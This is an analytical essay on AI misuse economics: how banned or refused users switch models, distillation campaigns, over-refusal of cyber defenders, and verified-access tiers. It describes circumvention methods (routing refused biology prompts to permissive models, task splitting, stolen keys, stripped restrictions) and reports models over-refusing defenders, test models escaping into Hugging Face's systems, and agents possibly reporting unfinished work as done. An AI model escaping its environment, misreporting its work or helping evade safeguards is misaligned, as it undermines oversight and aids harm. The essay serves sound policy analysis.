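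The black market for model access also has a lemons problem, because buyers can't tell which model is answering them. One group advertised cheap Claude access, but passed its customers' requests to a different model and stole their account details. Any honest resellers will find it harder to compete with sellers like this, which makes returning through a reseller a little less attractive to banned users.

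Chinese influence operations have used both kinds of model. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two operations that wrote posts and made images with ChatGPT, although they needed VPNs to reach it and could have used Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI couldn't determine why they chose ChatGPT. It may have refused few of their requests, since short posts about electricity prices look much like anybody else's. If so, the example above would predict their choice.

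Another operator seems to have used both kinds of model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT edit status reports on a large online harassment programme. According to those reports, the programme relied mainly on models running on its own machines, and teams in the user's province had experimented with versions of DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI couldn't confirm this.

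### Switching and combining

The clearest case of switching because of safeguards involves Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that wanted to copy the cybersecurity abilities of American models. It first tried Fable and gave up after the safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic then saw Zhipu employees move to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". They did not move to an open-weight model, which would have been of little use because Zhipu makes open-weight models itself and was trying to copy something better.

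A biology case looks more like the last column of the table. An unnamed platform gave covert access to American models to dozens of life scientists in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. Some of the scientists were planning to alter the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. When Claude's safeguards began blocking requests, the platform's developer built a mechanism that sent refused requests to a competitor's model. A later version routed biology prompts to more permissive models from the start, and one of the software's tests failed if a prompt that Claude normally rejected reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, because the developer had described the job as fixing excessive refusals.

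These were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they meant harm, so they may not be misuse-prone in the sense used here. But the case shows that people who meet refusals can automate the switch and keep using the stronger model for everything else.

Another researcher, also outside the countries Anthropic serves, spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Safeguards on stronger models blocked this work, so the researcher did all of it with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with them, and Anthropic judged their help to be mostly clerical. Because the researcher moved to less capable models without leaving Anthropic, the company could still see the activity.

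Many attackers don't need to switch to a more permissive model. A Chinese studio ran more than twenty dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people and talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Another company's small model suggested replies for the real people the studio had hired, and an image model made the profile pictures. The studio seems to have picked each model because it suited the job. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled, because the instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app and the fraud wasn't visible within a single conversation.

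Users can also get around refusals by breaking a harmful job into harmless-looking parts. OpenAI's October 2025 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a Russian-speaking malware developer whose direct requests ChatGPT refused. The developer then asked for building blocks, such as code to read a browser's stored passwords, and probably assembled them elsewhere. A model may refuse nearly all openly malicious requests but far fewer of the requests a competent attacker actually sends.

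### What followed bans and refusals

Banned users often come back. The operator of the biology platform regained access within days of Anthropic's ban in May 2026, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. When Anthropic closed one pool of accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude, the traffic moved to a second pool. A lone hacker ran a month-long campaign against European political parties entirely on stolen keys, so closing the hacker's own account would not have stopped it.

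Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group that used stolen customer credentials to get into the company's AI services, altered what the services would do, and resold access with instructions for making nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. These users kept the capable model and removed its restrictions, an option that the worked example leaves out.

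Other misuse-prone users move to a different company. Anthropic exposed an influence operation in 2025, and OpenAI says it had disrupted the same actor the year before. In 2026, a tip from OpenAI about people returning to its platform led Anthropic to an account that was mass-producing political posts in Kenya.

A ban can also come too late to stop misuse. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's design work but did not shut the system down. In a case like this, the capable model contributes to the harm during development, and a permissive model is enough to run the product.

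In October 2025 the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. Later that month the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. The campaign's YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the most popular image OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108. The refusal probably doesn't explain the small audience, because operations that did get ChatGPT's help with posts about American technology policy also attracted almost no attention, and most influence operations fail to find an audience whichever model they use.

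### What a provider can't see

Each company studies mainly its own users, which biases this evidence towards people who stayed or came back. Anthropic learned of the biology platform's new routing because the developer had asked Claude to write it, and OpenAI learned of the Takaichi campaign because the user wanted a report edited. Someone who switches to an open-weight model after one refusal and never returns will not appear in any provider's report. We therefore can't estimate the fraction of misuse that takes place on permissive models from these reports, which probably make capable models look more popular with attackers than they are.

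AI companies know that each of them sees only part of the misuse. OpenAI wrote in the June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that it is "only one part of the world of AI" and welcomed reports from its competitors. Anthropic (2025) argued that its own cases probably reflect wider patterns, which may be true of attackers' methods but is harder to believe of their choice of model. Google has a somewhat broader view because its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on its Mandiant unit's investigations of break-ins as well as on use of its Gemini model, so it can cover attacks that didn't involve Gemini.

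The cases are also unusual, because Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones. It has a commercial interest in reporting that its newest safeguards work, although it published several cases in which its safeguards failed.

### Are heavy users riskier?

In Heinsalu's model, the mix of people in the pool depends on the high-risk people also being the most active. The best evidence of very heavy use by rule-breakers in AI comes from distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Companies legitimately distill their own models, but in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000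 to DeepSeek.

The September report's counts for five companies add up to about 190 million exchanges, most of them Alibaba's. The counts cover different periods, and most of the figures for the number of accounts cover only part of a campaign.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
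| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | – |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |

Alibaba and Moonshot were among the heaviest users of Claude, but many of their accounts would have looked ordinary. At its peak, Alibaba was sending nearly 3 million requests a day, or about 850 per account. That is a lot for a person typing questions, but a programmer using a coding agent might send as many. Moonshot's operation sent almost 300,000 requests over ten days, or about 56 per account. One network of resellers also mixed requests used to copy Claude with unrelated customers' requests to make the copying harder to spot.

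One account may also serve many people. An account that sent tens of thousands of messages in a few days belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers. One of them, a light user by volume, spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Counting requests per account can therefore be misleading about both the heaviest and the lightest users.

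It is also doubtful whether these companies are misuse-prone in the relevant sense. They mostly wanted help with programming and reasoning, and the direct harm was to Anthropic. The wider danger is that they may release a similar model without Anthropic's safeguards. Google (2026) reports that private companies around the world frequently make similar attempts on its own models, and treats these as corporate espionage.

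In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored the risk of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The score, from 0 to 100, combined what they knew of the attacker, how much the model had contributed and the actual or possible damage. The number of different attack techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation. An espionage group with the maximum score had used 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts had used more. They conclude that the most dangerous attackers "are not always the loudest or the most prolific".

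This doesn't settle the question, because the number of techniques isn't the number of requests and the study has no ordinary users for comparison. Looking only at banned accounts can also hide a real connection between how active users are and how dangerous their requests are. If Anthropic tends to catch people either because they are very active or because they ask for something very dangerous, the two will look less related among those it catches than among users in general. Providers don't appear to have published any data linking how much people use an AI model to how likely they are to misuse it. Whether heavy users are riskier is unknown, so the model's assumption that they are may not hold here.

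### Displacement in other markets

Other online services offer better evidence on what people do after a platform shuts them out. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) followed two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. One supported Donald Trump, and the other consisted of "incels", men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move, but signs of toxicity and radicalisation increased among the Trump supporters who moved.

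Laws that require pornography sites to check visitors' ages seem to have caused more displacement. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025) used Google search data to compare American states that passed such laws with similar states that hadn't. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by about 51%. Searches for the largest one that didn't comply rose by about 48%, and searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose by about 24%. Many people evidently looked for a way around the checks, but we can't subtract one percentage from another to get the net effect, because the sites started from different levels and not every search leads to a visit.

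People join a forum because other people are there, so a community that moves loses value with each member who doesn't follow. One pornography site is much like another, and its visitors don't depend on one another. AI models resemble pornography sites in that a fraudster doesn't care who else uses the model, but the alternative model is often noticeably worse. I therefore expect displacement in AI to be high for easy tasks, where one model is nearly as good as another, and lower for hard ones.

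### Whether safeguards reduce total harm

In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) calls the guardrails on hosted models "modestly effective" and thinks preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical. Training away an open-weight model's refusals only slightly reduces its ability, and uncensored versions of popular models are already easy to find. On this view, safeguards at best force well-funded attackers to supply their own computers and accept slightly worse results. In the example, the permissive model would be worth perhaps 9 against the guarded model's 10, so even perfect safeguards would reduce harm by only a tenth.

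The main reply is that a small loss of capability can matter a great deal. The example used value to the user as a measure of harm, but some attacks either work or don't. Pushing an attacker from a model worth 10 to one worth 7 prevents an attack that needs at least 8, but not one that needs only 3, as a phishing email may. The bird flu case is some evidence for the reply, since Anthropic thought the weaker models had helped far less than its better ones would have. But that is the company's own estimate, and nobody observed what the researcher would have done with a stronger model.

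Rescorla's argument is also mainly about attackers with money. Someone acting on impulse, or with little technical skill, may not bother to set up another model after a refusal. These people almost never appear in threat reports, which concentrate on organised groups, so the reports may understate how much harm safeguards prevent. Neither side can say with much confidence how many such people there are or how much damage they could do.

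On this evidence, safeguards probably reduce total harm from difficult tasks such as advanced biology, and make much less difference to spam, simple fraud and propaganda. I am less sure of the first claim, because it relies on a few cases that a provider chose and interpreted.

Distillation could weaken safeguards at every provider at once. If copying raised the value of the best permissive model from 4 to 7, the refusal rate at which a misuse-prone user leaves would fall from 60% to 30%, and the least harm that a single provider could achieve would rise from 4 to 7. Anthropic says that Chinese companies' recent progress depends in significant part on copied abilities, a claim that supports its campaign for limits on chip exports to China. Rescorla notes that DeepSeek doesn't describe this kind of copying in its technical report on R1, though it acknowledges that some AI-generated text may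 have got into the data. Rescorla also doubts that providers can keep all the copiers out, because they make up so little of the traffic. OpenAI was reportedly answering over 2 billion queries a day in 2025, and Alibaba's peak would have been about 0.15% of that.

Permissive models catch up with more capable ones even without copying them. According to Rescorla, the best Chinese models, which are also the best open-weight ones, have trailed the leading American models by six months to a year. If that continues, a safeguard on a new ability mostly delays its misuse by about that long. The delay is very valuable if defenders use it, for example to find and fix software flaws before attackers have an unguarded model that can find the same ones.

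## What refusals do to legitimate users

A provider that tightens its safeguards could start an adverse-selection spiral if it drives away benign users faster than misuse-prone ones. This could happen in cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things and attackers have more reason to disguise their requests.

### How defenders can leave while attackers stay

Suppose 500 defenders and 100 attackers, all equally active, send security requests to the guarded model from the earlier example. Its answers are worth 10 to anyone, and the permissive model's answers are worth 7. Defenders describe their work plainly, and the guarded model refuses 40% of their requests, so they get an average of 6 per request and switch to the permissive model. Attackers disguise their requests and are refused only 20% of the time, so they get an average of 8 and stay. The attackers'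 share of the guarded model's security traffic rises from 17% to 100%, although their number hasn't changed.

If the model refuses 20% of defenders' requests and 40% of attackers', the attackers leave instead and their share falls to zero. The table gives totals for one request per person and again uses value to the attacker as a rough stand-in for harm.

| Refusals | Who stays | Attackers' share | Value to defenders | Harm |
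|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone | 17% | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 40% of defenders' requests, 20% of attackers' | Attackers | 100% | 3,500 | 800 |
| 20% of defenders' requests, 40% of attackers' | Defenders | 0% | 4,000 | 700 |

Harm falls even when only attackers stay, because the model still refuses a fifth of what they ask. The main loss is to defenders, who now work with a weaker tool. The spiral also ends differently from the one in insurance. Once only attackers are left, the provider can refuse every security request without hurting any defender, and harm falls to 700, but defenders then have no reason to come back.

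The jump to 100% depends on everyone having the same alternative. If the permissive model's value were spread evenly between 0 and 10 across users, 40% of the defenders and 20% of the attackers would leave, and the attackers' share would rise only to 21%. Their share of answered requests would also be 21% if everyone used both models and sent the permissive one only the requests that the guarded one refused. As in the disease model, the mix depends on which group cuts back by the larger proportion.

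Safeguards that treat attackers and defenders alike can still end up blocking defenders more often, because an attacker may reword a refused request several times while a defender gives up after the first refusal.

### Refusals at a student cyber-defence competition

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) conducted the most detailed study of how often models refuse cybersecurity defenders, *Defensive Refusal Bias*. They collected 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a defender at a sanctioned event, so they counted every refusal as a failure.

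The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, all from 2024, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama, the open-weight model, 6.6%. Refusals were most common for system hardening (closing off weak points in a system), at 43.8%, followed by malware analysis at 34.3%, vulnerability assessment at 22.7% and incident response at 18.9%. The models refused no requests for log analysis.

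Prompts that contained one of eleven security terms, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", were refused 30.5% of the time, 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other prompts. These percentages imply that only about 120 prompts contained such a term. They were also not reworded versions of the other prompts, so some may have asked for riskier things.

The models probably reacted to the overall meaning of a prompt rather than to particular words. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse. One that used only whether a prompt contained a security term or a claim of authorisation scored 0.57, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One that used a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.83. A defender therefore can't rely on avoiding a few words to prevent a refusal, because the subject itself resembles an attack.

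Stating authorisation seemed to make refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of prompts with phrases such as "blue team" (the defending side in an exercise) or "authorized", compared with 11.6% of prompts without them. For prompts with both a security term and a claim of authorisation, the refusal rate was 50%, although the published percentages imply only about ten such prompts. When the researchers rewrote refused prompts to remove the claim, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of this fall may come from asking again, since a model doesn't always give the same answer twice.

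Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to distrust these claims because attackers often make them falsely. That would hurt honest defenders more than attackers, who can say whatever works. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* describes three leading models that refused a request, then agreed to the same actions when the user stated a different purpose.

The measured refusal rates are probably higher than the true rates. The researchers detected refusals by searching the answers for set phrases. When they checked 200 answers by hand, they counted 35% as refusals, while the search had counted 50%. They therefore call their rates upper bounds. One of the phrases was "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware might also contain, so the error could be largest for the security tasks that appear to have the highest rates.

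More importantly for adverse selection, the study included no attackers. It estimates how often models refuse defenders, but the mix of users also depends on how often models refuse attackers who hide their intent. We also can't assume the 2024 rates hold for newer models. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that adding the same defence to different models can cause very different rates of mistaken refusal, with more mistakes on ambiguous prompts.

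### What newer safeguards block by mistake

Security researchers complained soon after Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, as saying that the model rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even requests to read a blog post. Outside tests found that the interruptions were concentrated in a few subjects. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* cites results from two testing firms. Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to a weaker model on about 8% of a broad set of tasks, while Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

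Much of this was deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A request then has to look very harmless to get through, whether or not it is harmful.

After Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June and Anthropic suspended the model that day. It returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic said the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often.

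The new classifier may have prevented very little harm. Anthropic's own tests showed that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and the company described the work as routine defence. In the example's terms, the alternative was worth about 10 for this task, so attackers lost almost nothing when Fable 5 stopped doing it. The main benefit may have been political, if the change helped end a suspension that had cut off every user.

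Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and *Access versus catastrophe* (Constantin, 2026) describes sessions from that period that stopped partway through a task. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August a retrained classifier reduced biology fallbacks, in which a request goes to a weaker model, by about 85%. The change mostly helped patients, students and clinicians. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

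Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September with cybersecurity safeguards that block 60% fewer harmless requests, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could also expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session. Part of the improvement came from a policy change that lets the model look for flaws in source code. Requests for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission, still go to a weaker model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 blocks less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

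Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing their scores in the system card gives a rough estimate of how much the safeguards reduce performance on ordinary work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult computing tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the gap is about twice the standard error of the difference, and chance could explain part of it. If the whole gap is due to Fable 5.1's safeguards, they lower its score by about 8% relative to Mythos 5.1's.

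The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that the benchmark has no cybersecurity tasks, so this loss fell on unrelated work such as physics simulation and formal proofs. But paddo quotes a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards", so the loss may be smaller with the September safeguards.

Refusal rates for advanced security work remain extremely high. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that in OpenAI's August tests, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of requests for things such as chains of exploits and ways around a login, while a version for vetted defenders answered 95%. OpenAI meant the general model's safeguards to block this work, so a professional who needs it has to get vetted or go elsewhere.

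None of this looks like an adverse selection spiral so far. Anthropic tightened its safeguards in July under government pressure, not because its pool of users had become riskier, and loosened them in August and September after customers complained.

### Defenders who turn to open-weight models

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, calls the harm that refusals do to defenders a "safety penalty". It argues that accepting this penalty used to be worthwhile because the leading commercial models were so much better, but that open-weight models have closed most of the gap. In the example, if the permissive model were worth 9 instead of 7, defenders would switch to it once the guarded model refused more than 10% of their requests.

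Its main example is Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security test broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines.

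According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the models that refused were Claude Opus and Fable. This was an error even by Anthropic's standards, since its July description of Fable 5's safeguards lists incident response and malware analysis among harmless uses that its classifiers are not supposed to block.

Cisco Talos says the switch delayed the response, while Hugging Face doesn't mention a delay and says that AI let it do in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face also saw an advantage in keeping the attacker's data and its own stolen credentials on its own machines, which is a reason to use a downloaded model even if no commercial model ever refuses. It advises defenders to have such a model ready before an attack, but adds that this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

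Cisco sells security products and data-centre equipment, so it could gain if more companies ran their own models, and Hugging Face's business depends on open-weight models. Despite these commercial interests, their accounts of the refusals are credible, because Anthropic and OpenAI admit to blocking legitimate security work. The accounts are weaker evidence of a general move to open-weight models, because Cisco Talos gives no figures for how many defenders have switched and says that most organisations couldn't have done what Hugging Face did.

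Cisco Talos recommends a gateway that sends every prompt to a commercial model first and passes only the refused ones to a model the organisation controls. The developer of the biology platform in the previous section built much the same thing. Such a gateway would also leave the mix of users much as it is, because the guarded model's provider still receives defenders' requests.

Attackers may be leaving as well. Cisco Talos says that state-backed attackers moved to models on their own machines after commercial providers banned them. If attackers and defenders left in the same proportion, the attackers' share of users on the guarded model wouldn't change. Cisco Talos presents the move as an unfair advantage for attackers, and it may be one, but it is the opposite of only attackers staying.

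### False alarms and blocked attacks

Providers reply that a false alarm often inconveniences the user very little, because a weaker model answers instead. Suppose refused requests in the example go to a fallback worth 5. Defenders then get 8 on average and attackers get 9, so everyone stays and the attackers' share remains at 17%. Defenders would stay with any fallback worth more than 2.5. Attackers make up a smaller share of users than when the model refused outright and the defenders left, but harm is higher, at 900 instead of 800.

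Tests on coding tasks support the claim that users lose little when a refused request falls back to another model. Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card for the original Fable 5, reports that 20.9% of the model's Terminal-Bench trials set off a safeguard and fell back to Opus 4.8, yet Fable 5 scored only slightly below Mythos 5. A fallback helps much less when the second model also refuses, as seems to have happened to Hugging Face. It can also fail for technical reasons. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task where its safeguards intervened.

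Anthropic reports that its safeguards interrupt fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about exploits or viruses. If 4% of sessions involved those subjects and the safeguards interrupted all of them, the average would still be only 4%. The figure is good evidence that most customers have little reason to leave, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how often the safeguards interrupt defenders.

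The providers' best argument is that blocking one attack can justify many false alarms. Suppose a false alarm wastes $20 of an analyst's time and a successful attack does $1 million of damage. Blocking one attack would then justify 50,000 false alarms. If 70% of blocked attackers succeed with another model, each block prevents an average of $300,000 in damage and justifies 15,000 false alarms. For biological weapons the number could be far higher, which is why Anthropic was willing to block nearly all biology at first. It says the alternative was to delay the model's general release by weeks or months.

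This argument is much weaker when other models can do the same task equally well, as with the flaws Amazon found. Refusing such tasks prevents almost no damage, so even a few false alarms may be too many. A false alarm can also cost far more than $20 if it comes during an attack. Campbell and colleagues worry especially about AI agents that defend a system on their own, because an agent might leave a step unfinished after a refusal and still report the job as done.

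Irregular proposes deciding what to refuse by comparing how much a request would help an attacker with how much it would help a defender, and by considering how often legitimate users make it. The decision would be based only on the request's technical content, not the user's stated purpose. Defenders would no longer be penalised for saying who they are, and attackers could no longer get help by lying about their purpose, although they could still split a harmful task into parts that look harmless.

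Attackers already disguise their requests as legitimate, but it doesn't always work. According to Fable 5.1's system card, testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get working exploits from the model. They reported eleven possible ways past its safeguards, ten of which involved splitting the task into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic allows. They never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Its safeguards therefore seem to stop both attackers and legitimate users on the hardest tasks, and disguise is more likely to give attackers an advantage on easier ones.

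### Data on who leaves

To find out whether refusals make the pool of users riskier, a provider would need to compare how much defenders and attackers reduce their use after it tightens its safeguards. The defenders could be customers whose security work it has verified, and the attackers could be accounts it later banned for attacks. If the defenders' security requests fell by 30% and the attackers' by 10%, the attackers' share of those requests would rise. The comparison would miss attackers the provider never caught, who are probably the best at avoiding refusals.

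The changes to Fable 5 offer some chances to do this. The July change is a poor test because users had just lost the model for more than two weeks and may have left for that reason. The August change is a better test because only the model's biology safeguards changed, but would-be attackers in biology are probably too rare to count. The September change is harder to interpret because the model and its price changed too.

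An experiment would show more clearly how many legitimate users false alarms drive away. The provider could randomly choose some users, stop blocking their requests in the safety margin, and compare how many of them were still active a few months later with the figure for other users. This would add little risk, because the provider already believes those requests are probably harmless.

The provider's records would still not show where people went. Organisations with a gateway like the one Cisco Talos describes could help, because their logs record which requests the commercial model refused and which model answered instead. Cisco Talos already advises security teams to track their refusal rates. If enough teams published their results, we would know how often current models refuse real defenders and how much of that work moves to open-weight models. Attackers won't publish this data, so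 investigators would have to infer from break-ins which models the attackers used.

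## Verified access to the most capable models

A provider that can't tell defenders from attackers by their requests can instead offer users a choice of terms. Economists call this screening. The side that can't see the risk designs terms that safe people will accept and risky people won't. An insurer, for example, might sell a cheap policy with a large deductible (the part of a claim that the customer pays) and an expensive policy without one. People who rarely claim prefer the cheap policy, and people who expect to make many claims prefer the expensive one, so the insurer learns something about their risk from what they buy.

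AI providers screen users by asking for proof of identity and purpose. Users who pass get a deployment that refuses fewer requests, while everyone else gets the public one with stricter safeguards.

### Terms that defenders accept and attackers don't

In the previous section's example, the guarded model's answers are worth 10 and the permissive model's are worth 7. The guarded model refuses 40% of defenders' requests and 20% of attackers'. Suppose the provider now offers verified access with no refusals. Each request is then worth 10 minus its share of the burden of verification, which includes paperwork, delay and lost privacy and is spread over all the user's later requests. Defenders would otherwise get 7 from the permissive model, so they join if their burden per request is below 3. Attackers get 8 from the guarded model by disguising their requests, so they stay out if their burden per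 request is above 2.

A check that lowered everyone's payoff by 2.5 would separate the two groups, even though attackers could pass it as easily as defenders, because attackers already do well without verified access. But once the defenders have moved to verified access, the provider can refuse every security request on the public model without hurting defenders. The attackers' only alternative to verified access is then the permissive model, worth 7, so they will want verified access unless the check lowers their payoff by more than 3. Defenders won't accept a loss of more than 3 either, so the check now has to lower attackers' payoff by more than it lowers defenders'.

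If verification costs each defender 1 and keeps every attacker out, the 500 defenders get a total value of 4,500 and the 100 attackers do harm of 700. In the previous section, the most that defenders could get at that level of harm was 4,000.

Verified access is worth less to users who combine models. A defender who sends refused requests to the permissive model already gets 8.8 on average, and would accept verification only if its burden were less than 1.2.

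A high price would be a poor screen, because an attacker who expects to make money may pay it more readily than a volunteer who maintains free software. Anthropic charges the same for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so price plays no part in its screening. Proof of identity should work better. Any user who provides it loses some privacy, but an attacker also risks prosecution, because the provider can connect a crime to a name. Evidence of past work is also harder for attackers to provide. An established testing firm may only need to send a link to its accreditation, but most attackers would have to forge an accreditation.

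### Stolen accounts and lax checks

The separation fails if attackers can get verified access without passing the check. An attacker who buys a stolen account pays the black-market price instead of the cost of verification. If that price is 1 per request, the attacker gets 9, which is more than either disguise or the permissive model offers. If all 100 attackers did this, harm would rise from 700 to 900.

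A lax check fails because a rejected attacker is no worse off. When the public model refuses all security requests, gaining access raises the value of a request from 7 to 10. Even a 5% chance of access is worth 0.15 per request, so attackers will apply if that outweighs the effort and expense of applying. Rejected applicants to Anthropic's programme can try again after seven days. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who applied ten times would have a 40% chance of being accepted at least once. The attempts probably aren't independent, since weak evidence is likely to fail again, but an attacker can improve a forged application after each rejection.

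Intruders target restricted models. According to a VKTR headline, an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" days after its launch.

### How Anthropic's tiers work

In April 2026, Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos-class model, to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that secure critical software. Glasswing had about 50 members before it expanded in June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* puts the expansion at about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries.

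On 9 June, Glasswing members got Mythos 5 and everyone else got Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answered Fable 5's flagged requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, while Mythos 5 scored far higher at skills such as exploit development. In the more than 95% of sessions that did not fall back to Opus 4.8, users got essentially the performance of Mythos 5 without verification.

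The US export controls of 12 June applied to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. This is an extreme case of the third condition for adverse selection, which is that everyone gets the same terms.

In August Anthropic added a way to use Mythos 5 without direct access to it. Business customers can have the model scan their code through Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they can't ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is highest when a user can steer the model, and much lower when the user receives only a patch or a security alert.

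An open application process for Mythos-class models followed in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, which had the following terms at the start of December.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
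| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, now often longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals applying for Defense Access need a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work and accept the programme's terms.

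Red Team Access also requires evidence of skill. A testing firm can show an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. An in-house team has to prove that its employer runs a serious security programme and that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The organisation must also attest that it runs background checks and controls the devices its testers use. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for Specialized Access.

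Even after approval, all three tiers forbid extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data, and Anthropic's biology safeguards stay in place. Biologists apply to a separate programme, so someone who steals a security firm's account doesn't also get help with biological viruses.

Verified access has become much less exclusive since June. An independent researcher with an ordinary subscription can now apply to use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work, although Anthropic describes the model as available to "vetted organizations".

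### How OpenAI's tiers work

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders OpenAI's general models with fewer safeguards, while Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, monitors what they do, restricts how they may use the models and has them attest to their purposes in a legal document. Individual members must also sign in with a hardware key, a physical device, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to gain access.

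OpenAI's August test of advanced security requests compared four combinations of model and access.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

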